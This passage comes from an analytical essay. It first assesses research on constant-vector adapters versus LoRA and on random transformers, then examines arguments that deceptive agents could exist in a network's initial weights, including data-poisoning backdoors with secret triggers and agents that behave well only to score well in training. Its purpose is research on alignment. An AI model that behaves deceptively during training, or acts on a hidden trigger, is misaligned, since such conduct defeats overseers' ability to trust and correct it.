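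The claim is weaker for language. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained weights in its input and output layers, predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million weights. It wrote nonsense that was mostly grammatical, such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower." Adding more frozen layers made its predictions slightly worse. Much of what it learned may therefore be in the input and output layers, which can store which words tend to follow which. The right baseline would be a network with the same trained input and output layers and nothing between them.

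### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues claim, in Aristotle's terms, that a pre-trained model already has expertise in many tasks "in potentiality", and that adapting it only puts that expertise to use. Their evidence comes from a shift adapter, which adds one learned vector to the internal state after each layer. The vector is the same for every input and position.

They compared it with LoRA, a common adapter that adds a small trainable matrix to each of the model's weight matrices, so its effect can vary with the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models with up to 27 billion weights, average accuracy was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the constant vectors. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contain 43,008 numbers and LoRA contains 9.2 million.

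Since the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model. But a constant vector can be enough even when the behaviour is new to the model, so its success doesn't show that the model already had the expertise. Gröger and colleagues also tested behaviours that the model could not have known. In one, the model had to replace the first letter of the input using an arbitrary cipher. In another, it had to answer with a word from an arbitrary table of 26 entries, chosen by the input's first letter. Constant vectors reached 80% on the cipher and 86% on the table.

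In these cases the vectors store the table and the model looks up the entries. Gröger and colleagues separated the part that stores the table from the part that triggers a lookup. When they added only the part that triggers a lookup, the model made up an entry 98% of the time. In larger tests, the vectors could hold about 200 entries. The 43,008 numbers take up about 690,000 bits at 16 bits each, so "only a constant" can still be a lot of information.

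Gröger and colleagues distinguish stored answers from existing abilities by testing the model on inputs absent from the training examples. After eight training examples of the table task, the constant vectors gave the right word for 28% of inputs whose first letter had appeared in training, but for only 0.1% of the others. With eight examples of a style, such as answering in French or like a pirate, the vectors produced 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave, measured on new instructions. This is good evidence that the model had to learn the table but already had some ability to answer in these styles.

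Success on new inputs is still not enough by itself, because ordinary training also teaches networks rules that work on new inputs. The claim needs a less trained network for comparison. Gröger and colleagues provide one by repeating the experiment on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training:

| Text read in pre-training | No adaptation | Constant vectors | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
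| 1 billion tokens | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 9 billion | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 105 billion | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 449 billion | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3,896 billion | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 0.30. The earliest version had been trained on a billion tokens, so it is not a fully untrained control, but a fully random network is unlikely to do better. The same intervention therefore works on a well-trained model but not on an almost untrained one. Because every row uses the same tasks, we can compare the versions without knowing how long each task's description would be without a network.

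The result also depends on the intervention. After OLMo-2-7B had read 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. Constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8 scripts at that point, but for 38 to 41 by 105 billion tokens. Someone who allows LoRA could therefore date the ability to 9 billion tokens or earlier, much sooner than someone who allows only constant vectors. Gröger and colleagues think the early LoRA adds what the model still lacks. LoRA's average effect, applied as a constant, produced none of the scripts at 9 billion tokens but 37 to 40 at 105 billion.

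The vectors do not always bring out expertise in the usual sense. The largest gain was on sorting encyclopedia articles by topic, where accuracy rose from 51% to 98%, while on medical entrance exam questions it rose only from 51% to 54%. Part of the overall improvement may come from showing the model which answers a task expects, rather than from bringing out hidden knowledge.

Gröger and colleagues also use constant shifts to explain why random changes to a trained model's weights so often improve it, a frequency that Gan and Isola measured as solution density. They suggest that a random change helps when it pushes the model's internal state into a region where the behaviour appears. To test this, they varied the strength and direction of the constant vectors for nine behaviours and measured how much variation left each behaviour intact. A random search then found improvements in 17% of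 the cases with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest.

This is probably only part of the explanation. On school maths problems, the median cosine between the internal changes caused by successful random perturbations and those caused by trained vectors was 0.23 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). Constant vectors trained on the perturbed models' answers recovered 48% of those models' improvement.

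The claim that still holds is that pre-training gives a model abilities that one constant vector per layer can bring out about as well as LoRA can. This claim concerns trained weights, and early versions of OLMo suggest that the random weights did not have these abilities in the same form.

### Unwanted agents in the starting weights

The remaining claim is Demski's worry that deception could be present before training. Demski raised it in 2021 in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* and returned to it in a discussion of a later post. The unwanted agent here is one that understands how it is being trained and behaves well only to get a good score. We can set out the argument as three premises:

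1. A large enough random network contains both the agent we want and one we don't want.
2. Training mostly selects from what is already there.
3. The unwanted agent can score as well in training as the wanted one.

If all three are true, the gradients have to favour the wanted agent specifically.

The first premise needs an estimate of size. On the earlier optimistic reading of the strong lottery ticket theorem, a random network with a trillion weights in 20 layers contains every ten-layer target network with up to about 100 million weights. A network of that size is a quarter as large as the largest Pythia model in the alignment-map experiments, and seems far too small to work out how it is being trained. Nobody knows how small such an agent could be, and the theorem doesn't yet cover most language models. A larger agent could still be present by chance, but the theorem gives no reason to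 expect it.

The second premise is about gradient descent, so a mask can't support it. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that good subnetworks can exist at the start without gradient descent finding them. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* asks whether wider networks are easier to train because the extra neurons provide more lottery tickets or simply because they give gradient descent more directions in which to escape when it gets stuck. Pinson's evidence about single neurons is far from sufficient to show that training selects whole agents.

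Demski's 2021 argument drew on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data so that a network behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger. If training only selects among candidates present from the start, the network that responds to the trigger must have been one of them. It would do as well on clean data as a network without that response, so training on clean data would not select against it.

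Kokotajlo suggested that the poisoned training might instead make an innocent ticket deceptive. By analogy, if someone brainwashed you into committing murder whenever you heard a codeword, the "ticket" for this would in a sense already have been inside you. But that ticket would just be you, and without the brainwashing you would not react to the codeword. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would ease the worry, but thought it fits less well with the view that training selects from the tangent space. As we saw, that view describes practical networks poorly.

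Description length supports Kokotajlo here. An attacker can choose the trigger after the random weights are fixed, in which case the information about which trigger to use comes from the poisoned examples. We can also test this by training the same random network on clean data. If it ignores the trigger, the response to the trigger depends on the poisoned data.

The third premise requires comparing the two agents. Kokotajlo's other suggestion was that harmless tickets might outnumber deceptive ones, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski thought this could work if the mathematics worked out. In another discussion of the 2021 post, a commenter feared the reverse, arguing that if training picks at random among the tickets that score well, and most of those are deceptive, we should expect deception. Another participant remarked that a rock also "contains" many deceptive agents in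 this sense. Both versions of the argument depend on the prior probability of each kind of agent, which neither side had estimated.

The discussion continued under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, where Demski describes a game in which a Builder proposes a solution and a Breaker looks for ways it could fail. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, conjectured that a model trained only to predict data and imitate people would not model its own training process in detail. Demski found this reasonable for smaller networks, but thought that the random subnetworks of a large enough network would already include both the wanted and the unwanted agent, so learning would have to distinguish between them.

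Turner answered that gradients point in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and that early in training this favours simple features such as edge detectors, which then influence what the network learns next. The network might eventually model its training and deceive people, but not right away.

Demski took this to be an argument from simplicity, and said that a simplicity measure that reliably excluded such agents would basically solve the problem. But no one had found one. The shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. Small circuits that do complicated tasks are also more likely to model the world than to list answers. Demski still thought the approach was worth trying.

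The two of them seem to have had different measures in mind. Program length and circuit size don't determine what gradient descent learns first, as the parity and random-label examples showed. Turner's claim is about gradient steps, so it could be right even if deceptive agents have short descriptions. Initial alignment is closer to the measure his claim needs, because it predicts that training will fail when no starting neuron is even slightly correlated with the target. But it applies only to the start of training. Once a network has learned a detailed model of the world, a deceptive agent might be only a few more gradient steps away, so we would have to repeat the measurement during training.

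Turner also objected that the same argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one, because some subnetwork could always model the training process and aim for a low loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Demski already thought that training would probably have to look inside the network instead of judging only its outputs. But it does show that the first premise contributes little. Turner complained that the argument gives no reason to single out deceptive agents, and the triviality argument implies that their mere presence can't be the reason.

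| Premise | Measure it needs | Present evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The random network contains both agents | size of the smallest network that behaves like each agent | the theorem covers only much smaller targets |
| Training selects from what is there | gradient steps and initial alignment | some neurons have a head start, but nobody has shown this for whole agents |
| The unwanted agent scores as well as the wanted one, and training may choose it | prior probability of each agent, and gradient steps to each | no estimates for realistic agents |

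The argument is still right that if an honest and a deceptive network give the same answers throughout training, a loss that depends only on those answers will be the same for both. This would be true even if the starting weights contained neither network. Researchers could study which kind of network training tends to produce by training many small random networks on data that fit both an honest rule and a deceptive one, then testing them on inputs where the rules differ. If a large share of the networks followed the deceptive rule, that would be a reason to worry, whether or not anyone could find that rule in the starting weights.
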